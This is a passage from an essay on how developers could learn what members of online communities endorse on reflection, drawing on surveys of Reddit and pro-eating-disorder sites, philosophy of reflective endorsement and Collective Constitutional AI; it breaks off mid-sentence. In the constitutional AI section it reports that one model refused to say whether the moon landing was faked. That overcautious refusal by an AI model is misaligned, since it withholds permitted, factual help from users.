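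A moderator told the researchers that the team had banned accusing others of bad faith because so many users did not consider such accusations rude. The moderators wrote this rule to change what members did, so it probably does not reflect what members already valued.

Respondents had made a median of four comments in the past month, compared with nine for the forum's typical commenter, and had older accounts. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results. Koshy and colleagues could not adjust for lurkers, whom Reddit offers no way to find, or for people who had stopped commenting because they disliked the moderation. If many people stopped for that reason, the survey overestimates agreement.

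### What members name and what they upvote

Goyal and colleagues compared the values they inferred from highly upvoted comments with the taxonomy built from members' own words. The two overlapped in four of the nine categories and 11 of the 29 narrower kinds of value.

The overlap is low in large part because comments cannot reveal some of members' views, such as whether they think the forum is too big. After leaving out the categories that comments could not reveal, Goyal and colleagues had found 11 of the remaining 18 values. The other seven also depended on information the researchers lacked, such as the forum's rules or who its users were.

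The matching values included accuracy, authenticity and inclusivity, but not humour or relatability, the most widespread qualities of upvoted comments. Perhaps people enjoy jokes but mention more serious things when a researcher asks what makes a community good. Or perhaps a member of r/funny who ranks "quality of content" first means good jokes. The ranking covered nine abstract nouns, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

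Upvotes did seem to match the rules in a few communities. r/depression and r/Showerthoughts have rules against giving advice, and Goyal and colleagues did not find guidance among the values of upvoted comments there. r/science and r/legaladvice discourage personal anecdotes, and the value "personal" was missing from both. The researchers suggest that guidelines shape what communities reward. However, they excluded comments that moderators had removed. Members may have upvoted plenty of advice and anecdotes before moderators deleted them, in which case the match shows only that moderators enforced the rules.

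### Wishes in pro-eating-disorder communities

Members' posts could differ most from what they want in a community built around something that harms them. Pro-eating-disorder sites carry pictures and text meant to inspire weight loss, and host forums where users encourage each other. Peebles, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *Disordered Eating in a Digital Age*, surveyed visitors to these sites. In 2006 the researchers asked the owners of 296 websites to post a link to the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 1,291 adults, 97% of them women, with an average age of 22.

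Support for the pro-eating-disorder movement was far from unanimous. About 44% supported it completely or very much, 40% somewhat or a little, and 16% not at all. The participants also saw their own health in very different ways:

- 31% described themselves as eating disordered by choice.
- 25% said they were sick.
- 13% were recovering or trying to recover.
- 11% said they were healthy.
- 20% gave another answer or a combination of these.

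The screening method of Chu and colleagues kept only a model's most common answer. Under that method, a model that perfectly matched these 1,291 people would produce the answer that the eating disorder was a choice, although 69% of them did not give that answer.

The sites were more mixed than their reputation. Digitale (2010), writing for Stanford's medical school, reports that the first large-scale analysis of their content found that most recognised eating disorders as a disease. So the content members read already showed part of their ambivalence.

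Peebles and colleagues also asked people why they had visited these sites in the past month. Those who had ever used a pro-recovery site answered the same questions about that kind of site.

| Answer | Pro-eating-disorder sites | Pro-recovery sites |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason: motivation for weight loss | 36.9% | 13.5% |
| Main reason: support | 26.3% | 28.9% |
| Main reason: curiosity | 7.8% | 33.4% |
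| Main reason: help with recovery | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Felt very or extremely supported by the site | 60.8% | 16.2% |

In one survey, only two people said they visited a pro-eating-disorder site mainly for help with recovery, but 159 described themselves as recovering or trying to recover, and 37% of participants had visited a pro-recovery site in the past month. A researcher who asks people only what they want from a website can therefore miss what they want for themselves.

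Many of these people would also be missing from a corpus of posts, because only 54% had posted messages, although 87% had read posts on the sites. Among heavy users, 36% supported the movement completely, compared with 7% of light users. Heavy users probably also wrote most of the posts, though the survey did not measure this. If they did, a corpus would overstate support for the movement.

The survey is 20 years old and excluded anyone under 18, although many people with eating disorders are younger. It could not reach people who had left. It also excluded sites whose owners had taken the content down after going into recovery, which removed some of the people most likely to have changed their minds. Participants volunteered through sites whose owners had agreed to help.

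Interviews and open-ended questions add detail that the percentages leave out. Williams and Reid's *Understanding the Experience of Ambivalence in Anorexia Nervosa* found that even people who wanted to maintain their anorexia were torn between keeping it and recovering. According to *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, a review that covers the study, the 14 participants came from pro-anorexia websites. They valued anorexia as a tool that gave them control, but also felt it taking control away as it came to dominate their thoughts and behaviour.

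Participants in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* had similarly mixed feelings. One felt more confident when her eating disorder was strong, but also wanted to be at a weight where she was not in danger. Another wished she could wake up eating normally, without going through recovery. Neither woman could have accurately answered "Do you want to recover?" with a yes or no. These studies are too small to show how common such feelings are, but they show that one person can sincerely hold conflicting wishes.

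Posts sometimes express this conflict too. *Pro-ana versus Pro-recovery*, which analysed posts on Twitter and Tumblr, describes a user who was proud of gaining weight in recovery but also partly sad about it. *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females* summarises a 2016 study of 57,911 posts from a large pro-anorexia forum. The forum's users had high rates of self-harm and suicide attempts, and were significantly more interested in treatment than people drawn to the other online communities in the study. A model trained on such a forum might therefore reproduce some of its members' wish for help, along with everything else they write.

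People may also look for different things online as they change. *Motives for using social networking sites* cites tentative evidence that people less ready to change use social media to find information about diets and exercise, while those more ready want to support others. An archive covering several years would contain posts from both stages of the same person's life, with nothing to mark which stage came later.

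A community's label can also be misleading. Jones, Blodgett Salafia and Leonard (2022), in *Users’ perceptions of how an unmoderated eating disorder community*, surveyed 29 people in Tumblr's recovery community. They described acceptance and encouragement, but also competition and comparing themselves with others. A developer would be taking a risk by assuming that everything in a pro-recovery archive was good for recovery.

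### Who answers, and how carefully

All these surveys depend on volunteers. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) criticises the questionnaires behind the Reddit taxonomy as limited in size and subject to selection bias. The larger Reddit survey is also subject to selection bias, since about 73% of its participants came through a campaign aimed at the biggest subreddits, and Reddit restricts advertising aimed at members of communities about pornography and other controversial topics. The survey was therefore weakest in some of the communities where a developer would most want to know whether posts reflect members' wishes.

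People may also give answers that make them look good. In the large Reddit survey, 97% of participants gave the researchers their usernames and let them see their posting history, which might discourage someone from admitting that they enjoy the insults. But anonymity doesn't guarantee honesty. In the anonymous eating disorder survey, 227 of the 1,456 people who finished admitted to lying somewhere in it, mostly about their age or weight, and others may have lied without admitting it. However, lying about one's age to get into a study is different from misreporting what one wants, and Peebles and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more truthful about sensitive subjects online.

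Members can agree with an abstract statement about their values while having different values in mind. In the questionnaire from *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences* (2025), Reddit users rate how far they agree that "Members of this community share the same values." On the running forum, one member might agree because everyone there admires toughness, and another because everyone is kind to beginners. They would give the same answer, but a model built on either idea would disappoint one of them.

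Most participants also answer quickly. The median participant in the large Reddit survey finished in about eight minutes. Someone who answered every question about two subreddits in that time would have made 54 judgments, or one every nine seconds, even without counting the general questions at the start. At that pace, participants can report opinions they already hold but hardly have time to form new ones.

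Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have given a "gut reaction" to comments that deserved more thought. Many members chose to keep comments that moderators had removed under a rule, then strongly supported that same rule later in the survey. The researchers did not ask anyone to choose between the two answers. If someone had pointed out the conflict, some members might have changed their minds about the comment, and others about the rule.

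## What does it mean to endorse a value on reflection, and can a community do it?

Many members of r/ChangeMyView supported a rule and also wanted to keep comments that moderators had removed under it. Finding out which of these views a member endorses on reflection requires deciding what counts as reflection. Philosophers have described reflection in several ways, and whether a member endorses or rejects a value can depend on which description is used.

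### Wanting to want something

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Class notes from Pomona College set out Frankfurt's definitions:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke or go for a run.
- A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire.
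- A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them, without wanting to take the drug. This doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition, and for Frankfurt, volitions are what matter.

Frankfurt then compares people who all take the same drug. The unwilling addict wants to resist the craving, the willing addict is delighted with it, and the "wanton" addict has never considered whether to want it. Someone who recorded only how often they took the drug could not tell them apart. Runners who train on sore shins may differ in the same way. One is glad to be that sort of person, another hates the compulsion, and a third has never thought about it. Only the first endorses training through pain. If a developer asks the third, that runner may make up an opinion on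 the spot.

But a second-order desire can be as ill-informed as any other. A runner may be ashamed of wanting to rest, and want to be rid of the desire, only because the forum's regulars mock people who rest. The Pomona notes also raise the question of why one should stop at the second order, since people can have desires about their second-order desires. In later articles, according to the philosopher Scanlon, Frankfurt asked which of these higher-order attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. This helps with a runner who half resents the shame, but not with one who is wholehearted and mistaken.

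### Making judgments and principles agree

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium fits the r/ChangeMyView case more closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other in light of relevant arguments and theories.

The method of reflective equilibrium usually starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not scared or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also lets them discard judgments they have little confidence in. They then look for principles that fit the remaining judgments, and may revise either when the two conflict. In a narrow equilibrium, people only make their existing views more consistent. In a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from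 fields such as psychology and economics, and any of their original judgments can change.

A member might support the rule that direct replies must challenge the poster's view, but want to keep a thoughtful reply that agrees with the poster. To reach a narrow equilibrium, the member might add an exception for replies with new evidence. To reach a wide one, the member might hear the moderators' case for strictness and accept the reply's removal, or conclude that the rule itself is a bad idea. The Reddit users who answered a survey question about every nine seconds had no time for either kind of reflection.

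According to class notes from Harvard University, the method doesn't assume that anyone will reach a final equilibrium, or that only one exists. Two members could therefore start with the same judgments, think equally carefully, and still disagree. If the order in which people hear arguments affects where they end up, whoever chooses the order has some control over what those people endorse.

### What a better-informed self would want

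Another approach is to ask what people would want under better conditions. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, reprinted from 1989) gives the general form of this view, in which our values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis points out that this leaves open questions including what "valuing" is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. His answer to the first is that to value something is to desire to desire it, which is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense. The question about "we" has no obvious answer for a forum whose members come and go.

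Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, applies the idea of reflective endorsement to one person's good. He imagines that a person, A, has a counterpart, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning about means and ends. In his account, A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to end up in A's position.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even knowing how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Railton adds that the liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and situation, not because Lonnie-Plus thinks so.

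A+, a person's fully informed counterpart, needs to give advice instead of just acting on A+'s own desires, because full information can remove a desire that the ordinary person should act on. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Their fully informed counterpart already knows the time and has no desire to look it up. Similarly, a fully informed runner would have no use for a scan of the shin, but would want the ordinary runner to get one.

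Developers cannot interview Lonnie-Plus, so the nearest substitute is to give real people information and time to reflect. Railton warns that this can disturb what it is meant to measure, because even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to change those preferences.

### Which better-informed self?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel concluded that the whole approach was unworkable. The LessWrong post sets out four of his objections.

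One problem is that a person's outlook changes over time, so a runner would have different fully informed counterparts at 20 and at 50, and they might give conflicting advice. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way of weighing one against the other.

Two more objections concern experience. Sobel argues that people can't judge some ways of living without having lived them, and that living one can make them unable to experience another with an open mind. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) uses first kisses as an example. Nobody can compare all their possible first kisses, because a person can have only one. The counterpart would therefore need to forget each life before starting the next, then remember them all at the end. Sobel objects that the remembered lives might seem very different from how they felt at the time, and that the process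 might drive the counterpart mad.

The remaining objection is that a counterpart used to near-perfection might see the ordinary person's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

The LessWrong post responds by replacing the single counterpart who has lived every life with a parliament of many counterparts, extrapolated from different moments and along different paths, who vote and trade with each other. This avoids the amnesia and gives the many voices a way to reach a decision. The post admits that the parliament may not answer the last objection, and that someone has to choose its members carefully. It adds that a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, while a method for helping an AI system find out what someone values only has to be accurate enough. This is a good reply for a developer, who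 needs to know whether to recommend rest and doesn't need to rank every possible life.

Connie Rosati objects that a fully informed advisor may lack authority over the person being advised. In a review of Rosati's 1995 paper, Norlin (1995) gives the case of someone who freely points out friends' faults. The advisor needs empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel, but a person without empathy may have no reason to care what an empathetic advisor wants for them. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like them to.

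Rosati also doubts that such an advisor is possible. To compare a life of close attention to others with a life of cheerful insensitivity, the advisor would have to appreciate both fully. But appreciating either life fully normally requires being the sort of person who lives that way, and an advisor who could switch between the two would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

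Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that this advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible, and that whether real people would care about the advice is a question for research. Norlin also notes that the objections apply to knowing everything about one's options. They are much weaker if the standard is what a person would want when calm and aware of the information available to them. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the original approach by counting people's ideals about what sort of person to be among their motivations. On that view, a tactless person who wishes to be kinder already has a reason to listen to the empathetic advisor.

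David Enoch raised a different problem, which Sobel's later paper tries to answer. If people's desires make things good for them, why should anyone "improve" the desires first? By comparison, it makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery would be irrelevant.

Sobel replies that an uninformed desire is often a desire for something that doesn't exist. A person may want to marry a high school sweetheart they imagine is compatible with them, when the real marriage would be miserable. Information makes the desire fit the real option. Similarly, cleansing the palate between samples helps people find out which ice cream they like best, and nobody has to know in advance which flavour they should prefer.

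The reply justifies less than a developer might want. It supports telling the runner what a stress fracture is like and how long one takes to heal, but not imagining the runner as more cautious or less vain, since those changes would replace the runner's desires without making them better informed. Most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections don't apply to this modest standard of an ordinary person with the relevant facts and time to think. The conflict between selves at different times remains, because the runner the night before the race and the same runner a year later might both be well informed and still disagree.

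### Why conduct doesn't show what people endorse

Working out members' values from what they do, instead of using imaginary advisors, requires further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person's behaviour as the product of two hidden parts. The reward R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns a reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's good sense, habits and biases. The behaviour itself is the policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. An explanation of the behaviour is a pair (p, R) that fits:

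p(R) = π

They make the task easier for the observer by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy. The observer can then predict everything the person will do, so further observation could not help.

Suppose a member of the running forum answers questions about injuries with boasts when vote counts are visible, and with sensible advice to rest when the counts are hidden. At least three explanations fit this behavior, so it doesn't prove that the member is showing off.

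| Explanation | What the member values | How the member chooses | What would help the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing off | Admiration, and helping newcomers when there is no admiration to win | Picks the most valuable reply | A funnier boast |
| Acting on impulse | Helping newcomers | Picks the most valuable reply, unless visible votes trigger a boast | A pause before posting |
| Sincere | Training through injury | Speaks honestly in front of an approving crowd and otherwise gives the safe answer | A training plan |

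Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because for every possible reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how much regret this ignorance could cause. Regret is the difference between the best result a person could have had and the one they got. Whatever an assistant does, the regret would be at least half the worst possible under some reward it can't rule out. For example, an assistant must recommend either rest or running. One is worth 1 to the member and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which. If it picks the wrong one, the regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, the average result is 0 and the regret is 1, half the maximum.

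Scientists often deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three absurd explanations:

- The member values nothing, and would behave this way whatever they valued.
- The member values exactly what they do. Every action they take is worth 1, every other action is worth 0, and they always pick the best.
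- The member values the opposite of what they do. Every action they take is worth −1, every other action is worth 0, and they always pick the worst.

Now take any explanation (p, R) that fits, including the true one. Applying p to R gives the policy, so a program for the explanation becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines, whose length is c₁:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

Each absurd explanation can in turn be written from the policy in a few lines, of length c₂:

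K(absurd) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the absurd ones, however much anyone knows about the member's behaviour.

We can't even use simplicity to distinguish a set of values from its exact opposite. Suppose a planner p turns a reward R into behaviour, and let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, and the program for the second pair is the first with little more than two minus signs added. So "wants to help newcomers and mostly manages it" is about as simple an explanation as "wants to harm newcomers and mostly fails".

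Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to contain detailed information about the person's biases. For example, how much people will pay for something can depend on an irrelevant number they have just seen, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short.

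### Who supplies the missing assumptions

In practice, nobody believes that a helpful member is trying to do harm and failing. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. They call them normative assumptions.

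Survey answers don't remove the need for them. Answering a question is also something a person does, so the policy includes it, and the answer counts as evidence of a value only if people usually mean what they say. Several assumptions could settle the case of the boasting runner:

- If people's calm choices reflect their values better than their hurried ones, a developer could make the member wait an hour before posting. A boast that the member then deleted was an impulse.
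- If people are honest in private, the developer could ask the member and believe the answer.
- If regret reveals a mistake, the developer could ask again a year later.
- If members know each other well, the regulars could say whether this one means it.

All of these are plausible, but each can fail. A runner may regret a reasonable risk because of bad luck, and a regular may take a friend's joke seriously. These can also conflict with each other, as when a member defends the boast in private and regrets it the following year.

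The developer usually makes the choice, often without noticing. Someone who trains a model on upvotes has assumed that an upvote expresses a preference. Kleinberg and colleagues openly made a similar assumption when they treated the preferences of a user's reflective side as the real ones.

The choice also depends on who makes it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. An account of what a runner "really" wants therefore partly reflects the person who gives it. A developer who has never been injured may interpret a boast differently from a physiotherapist who sees injured runners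 every day. If the developer writes down the assumption behind their interpretation, members can at least dispute it.

### From members to the group

A developer who knew what every member endorsed would still have to work out what the community endorses. The simplest method is to count members. If 7,900 of 10,000 runners on a forum would, on reflection, tell injured people to rest, then most of the community endorses rest. But that count describes individuals, and it doesn't show that the forum has a view of its own.

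The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that a group has a view when its members have jointly committed to upholding it as a body. One of Gilbert's examples is a discussion group that settles on an interpretation of a poem. The interpretation can be the group's view even if members privately prefer a different one, and a member who contradicts it without adding "personally" can expect the rest to object.

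A team of moderators who draft a rule together could fit this description. The 9,000 lurkers on the running forum fit it less well, because they never took part in a decision and may not have read the rule. If they are committed to it at all, they are committed only weakly, by having known the forum had rules and kept reading. On Gilbert's account, then, "the community endorses this rule" will often be true only of the moderators and some regulars.

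Christian List and Philip Pettit identified a further problem that arises when a group must answer several connected questions. Suppose 30 members of the running forum are deciding whether a reply telling a newcomer to rest should stay up. They all agree that it should stay if the advice is both safe and needed before the newcomer sees a doctor, and that it should otherwise be removed.

| Members | Is the advice safe? | Does the newcomer need it now? | Should the reply stay? |
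|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of all 30 | Yes (20 to 10) | Yes (20 to 10) | No (20 to 10) |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each member's view is consistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Most members think the advice is safe, and most think the newcomer needs it. By their own standard the reply should stay, yet most want it removed. Two developers could therefore both follow the majority and train a model to do opposite things. One who asked only for the verdict would train it to remove the reply, while one who asked about the reasons would train it to keep the reply.

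In 2002, List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule can't fully solve the problem. When questions are connected like these, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, count members equally, settle every question by the same rule using only the members' answers to that question, and always give the group complete and consistent views. The 30 runners could give up one of these conditions by voting on the reasons and deriving the verdict from the results, but they would then keep the reply although 20 of them want it gone.

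List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its views consistent in this way can hold views that most of its members don't share. A parliament of one person's possible selves could face the same dilemma if it voted on several connected questions.

Reflection may help if it leads members to agree more about the reasons. A physiotherapist could tell the runners whether the advice is safe, and if all 30 accepted the answer, the inconsistency would disappear. But if members disagree about values as well as facts, the dilemma may remain however long they reflect. So a community can endorse something as a group only if it has some way to notice conflicts among its views and decide which views to change. A forum that openly debates its rules has the beginnings of such a process, but an archive of posts and votes does not.

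### Criticising a forum by its own standards

Somebody has to point out the conflict between what a community does and what it values. The political theorist Michael Walzer uses the term "connected critic" for someone who belongs to a community and criticises it by appealing to values its members already hold. His model is the biblical prophet Amos, who condemned rich Israelites for observing religious festivals while oppressing the poor. Amos's listeners claimed to honour the laws they were breaking. Walzer contrasts Amos with Jonah, who arrived in Nineveh as a stranger and announced that the city would be destroyed.

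On the running forum, the connected critic might be a regular who has boasted as much as anyone. They could point out that the forum's welcome message promises to look after beginners and that everyone was kind when a well-known member had to give up running, yet the same people now mock newcomers who ask whether to rest. A physiotherapist who had never used the forum could give the same advice, but members could more easily dismiss an outsider as someone who doesn't understand runners.

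Walzer thinks critics can nearly always find grounds for criticism in a community's own values, because even powerful people have to justify themselves in terms that others accept, and critics can then use those terms against them. For a developer, serving a community's values can therefore mean disagreeing with most of its posts.

A weakness of this approach is that the regulars could reply that toughness is the forum's deepest value and the welcome message is just politeness. Walzer treats such arguments as disputes about the best interpretation of a shared tradition, and has no formula for settling them. A developer who programs a model to appeal to "what this forum stands for" has taken a side in that dispute. And if even a community's deepest shared values are cruel, a critic who uses only those values has little basis for objecting.

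### Values that people learn from hardship or from the group

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable to describe people whose desires shrink to fit what they can get. Suppose many of the runners can't afford treatment and have come to admire those who manage without it.

Railton's test may not reveal this. The well-informed counterpart is advising a runner who can't afford a physiotherapist, and might reasonably recommend taking pride in toughness. A developer could also ask what the runner would want if treatment were free. If the pride would vanish, it was probably a way of coping. But people can have good reason to be glad of how they adapted. Someone who loses the ability to run may come to love swimming, and would object if a developer treated that love as just a way of coping. Elster distinguishes deliberately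 shaping one's desires to fit one's situation from having them change without noticing, though an outsider would often struggle to tell which had happened.

A forum can also teach its members the values that it then appears to serve. The Pomona notes raise the question of whether it matters, for Frankfurt, how a person's desires came to agree with each other, since upbringing alone might have produced the agreement. A value's origin can't be enough to discredit it, because everyone learned their values somewhere. A better test is whether people still hold the value once they know how they acquired it. For example, a runner who admires toughness because everyone else on the forum seems to admire it could learn that most members privately disagree. If the runner's admiration then fades, it depended on a mistake about other people. A runner who still admires toughness can fairly call the value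 their own, even if they learned it from the forum.

### Members who would leave

Some members would, on reflection, want to leave the community. Peebles and colleagues' survey of pro-eating-disorder sites included people who were trying to recover, some of whom might have been better off elsewhere. Serving such a person could mean helping them leave.

This affects any count of what a community endorses. Imagine a forum of 100 people devoted to extreme dieting, 60 of whom would quit if they were well informed and had time to think. If a developer counts everyone, 40% endorse the forum's purpose, but the figure rises to 100% if the developer counts only those who would choose to remain, although nobody has changed their mind. The same thing happens gradually on real forums as unhappy members leave, so a survey of those who remain can show growing support for a purpose that has been driving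 people out. A developer therefore has to answer Lewis's question about who "we" are before counting. Including the people who would leave seems fairer, since the forum is affecting them now.

### Members who endorse cruelty

A harder case is a member who enjoys tormenting outsiders, learns exactly what it does to them, thinks it over calmly, and still approves. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person must have made a mistake.

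Simon Blackburn thinks that cruel people need not be reasoning badly, and compares the search for an argument that would prove them irrational to the search for the holy grail. Smith (1989) replies that being malignant is itself a way of failing to respond to good reasons. It is uncontroversial that someone who wants an end has a reason to take the means to it. Perhaps it is equally a principle of reason, Smith suggests, that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, you have some reason to do so. If that principle is valid, anyone who deliberated properly would be moved by it, and a cruel member of the community has not finished reflecting.

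Smith concedes that the principle may not be valid, in which case the argument fails. Even if it is valid, it is of little help to a developer, because it would show that the cruel member is mistaken but not that any realistic amount of information and time would correct the mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment and still get things grossly wrong.

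How a developer sets up the reflection could affect its outcome. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels some uncertain attraction to equality and liberty. If the process discards judgments that people hold with little confidence, it discards the ones that might have led this person to better values. Keeping them would make that change more likely, though some people may feel no such attraction.

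Railton discusses a character from David Hume, the "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it pays. The knave understands what justice is and agrees that cheating is unjust, but asks what that has to do with them. Railton uses the case to distinguish what a person values from what meets a standard the person recognises as genuine. If the members of a board were all knaves, they could accurately describe their own cruelty as unjust and still endorse it.

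What members endorse is therefore a different question from what a developer may help them do. Most accounts of reflective endorsement were not meant to answer the second question. Railton's test, for example, defines what is good for a person in a sense he explicitly calls non-moral. We can use it to work out what Lonnie should drink, but not whether he may steal the drink.

Whether people's endorsement is enough to justify helping them depends largely on who could be harmed. A runner who understands the risk of a fracture and wants to race anyway is mostly risking their own leg, so a model could reasonably help with the training plan after giving a clear warning. If the same runner wants help persuading an anxious newcomer to race injured, the runner's endorsement isn't enough, because the newcomer hasn't agreed to the risk. Similarly, even if every member of a board endorses harassing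 a stranger, that doesn't justify it, because the stranger had no say.

A developer therefore needs some limits that do not come from the community and must defend them on other grounds, such as the rights of the people affected. These limits apply to particular requests, so a model can refuse to help members harass a stranger and still help the same members fix a laptop.

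## How can a model be built on what members endorse?

The main methods begin by asking people what they want from a model. They differ a good deal in how much they help people reflect, for example by giving them more time, a concrete case or someone to argue with.

### A constitution by vote

Constitutional AI is a training method from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Developers write a list of principles, called a "constitution", and a language model uses it to judge which of two replies is better. Training on these judgments requires far fewer human ratings. A small group of developers originally chose Claude's principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which tries to give the public more influence over AI, let a sample of Americans choose the principles for an experimental model.

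For the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography, but screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. Together they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

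To choose among these, an algorithm sorted participants into opinion groups by how they had voted. It found two. Each statement's score, its group-aware consensus, is the product of the shares of each group that agreed with it:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all groups g

Suppose the running forum has a large group with 80% of the members and a small one with 20%. If 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one agree with "Admire people who train through pain", about 80% of all members agree, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If 88% and 84% agree with "Never mock a beginner's question", it scores 0.74. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, and this put the cut-off at about 0.72. The rule about beginners would have passed, but the one about pain would have failed despite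 its large majority.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The formula stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it doesn't protect people who are too few to form a group, or who vote like everyone else on most statements and differ on one that matters to them. The number of groups also affects the result. If the agreement rate is 90% in every group, a statement passes the cut-off with three groups (0.73) and fails with four (0.66).

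The researchers reworded each chosen statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on adapting to people with disabilities.

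The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly preferred the Anthropic version on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the Anthropic version refused to answer.

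On a test that compares a model's answers with opinion polls, the public version's answers were slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning than the Anthropic version's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public version declined to give opinions more often, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A developer who judged the models by resemblance would have counted this result as a failure, even though the public version was apparently doing what participants asked for.

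Huang and colleagues had only indirect evidence that the model followed the participants' principles, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted. Participants could read other people's statements but mostly voted on single sentences without hearing arguments for or against them, so the constitution records stated values, filtered for broad agreement.

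### Communities that wrote their own

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a later version for smaller groups. Members write and vote on principles in the same way, but nobody retrains the model. For each question, the model checks the constitution, drafts a reply, compares the draft with the principles and revises it. This is much cheaper than training, and a group can change its constitution at any time.

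Groups of Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and Americans returning from long prison sentences all completed the process and got working models. The journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English with local examples. The former prisoners wanted one that always told people to speak to a lawyer before speaking to a parole officer.

The groups then hardly used the models. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people who want help with a private task can tell an ordinary chatbot what they need. It now recommends the method for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a school district's AI tutor. It also found that people agreed easily on "be fair" but struggled to define what this meant for a model's behaviour. It suggests starting from questions that existing models get wrong.

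The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Model Library* lists more than 20 published models, but communities did not make all of them. Some come from companies and classroom exercises, and two are based on quotations from the film directors Werner Herzog and David Lynch.

### Interviews about what matters

Klingefjord and colleagues objected that voting on statements produces principles too vague to guide a model. Their examples from the Polis exercise include the principles that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. People who agree with either principle can still want quite different replies.

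In moral graph elicitation, a value is a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for catching up with an old friend might check whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the check for quiet reflects a value, because being open is just a practical requirement.

They tried the method in a study with 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete these steps:

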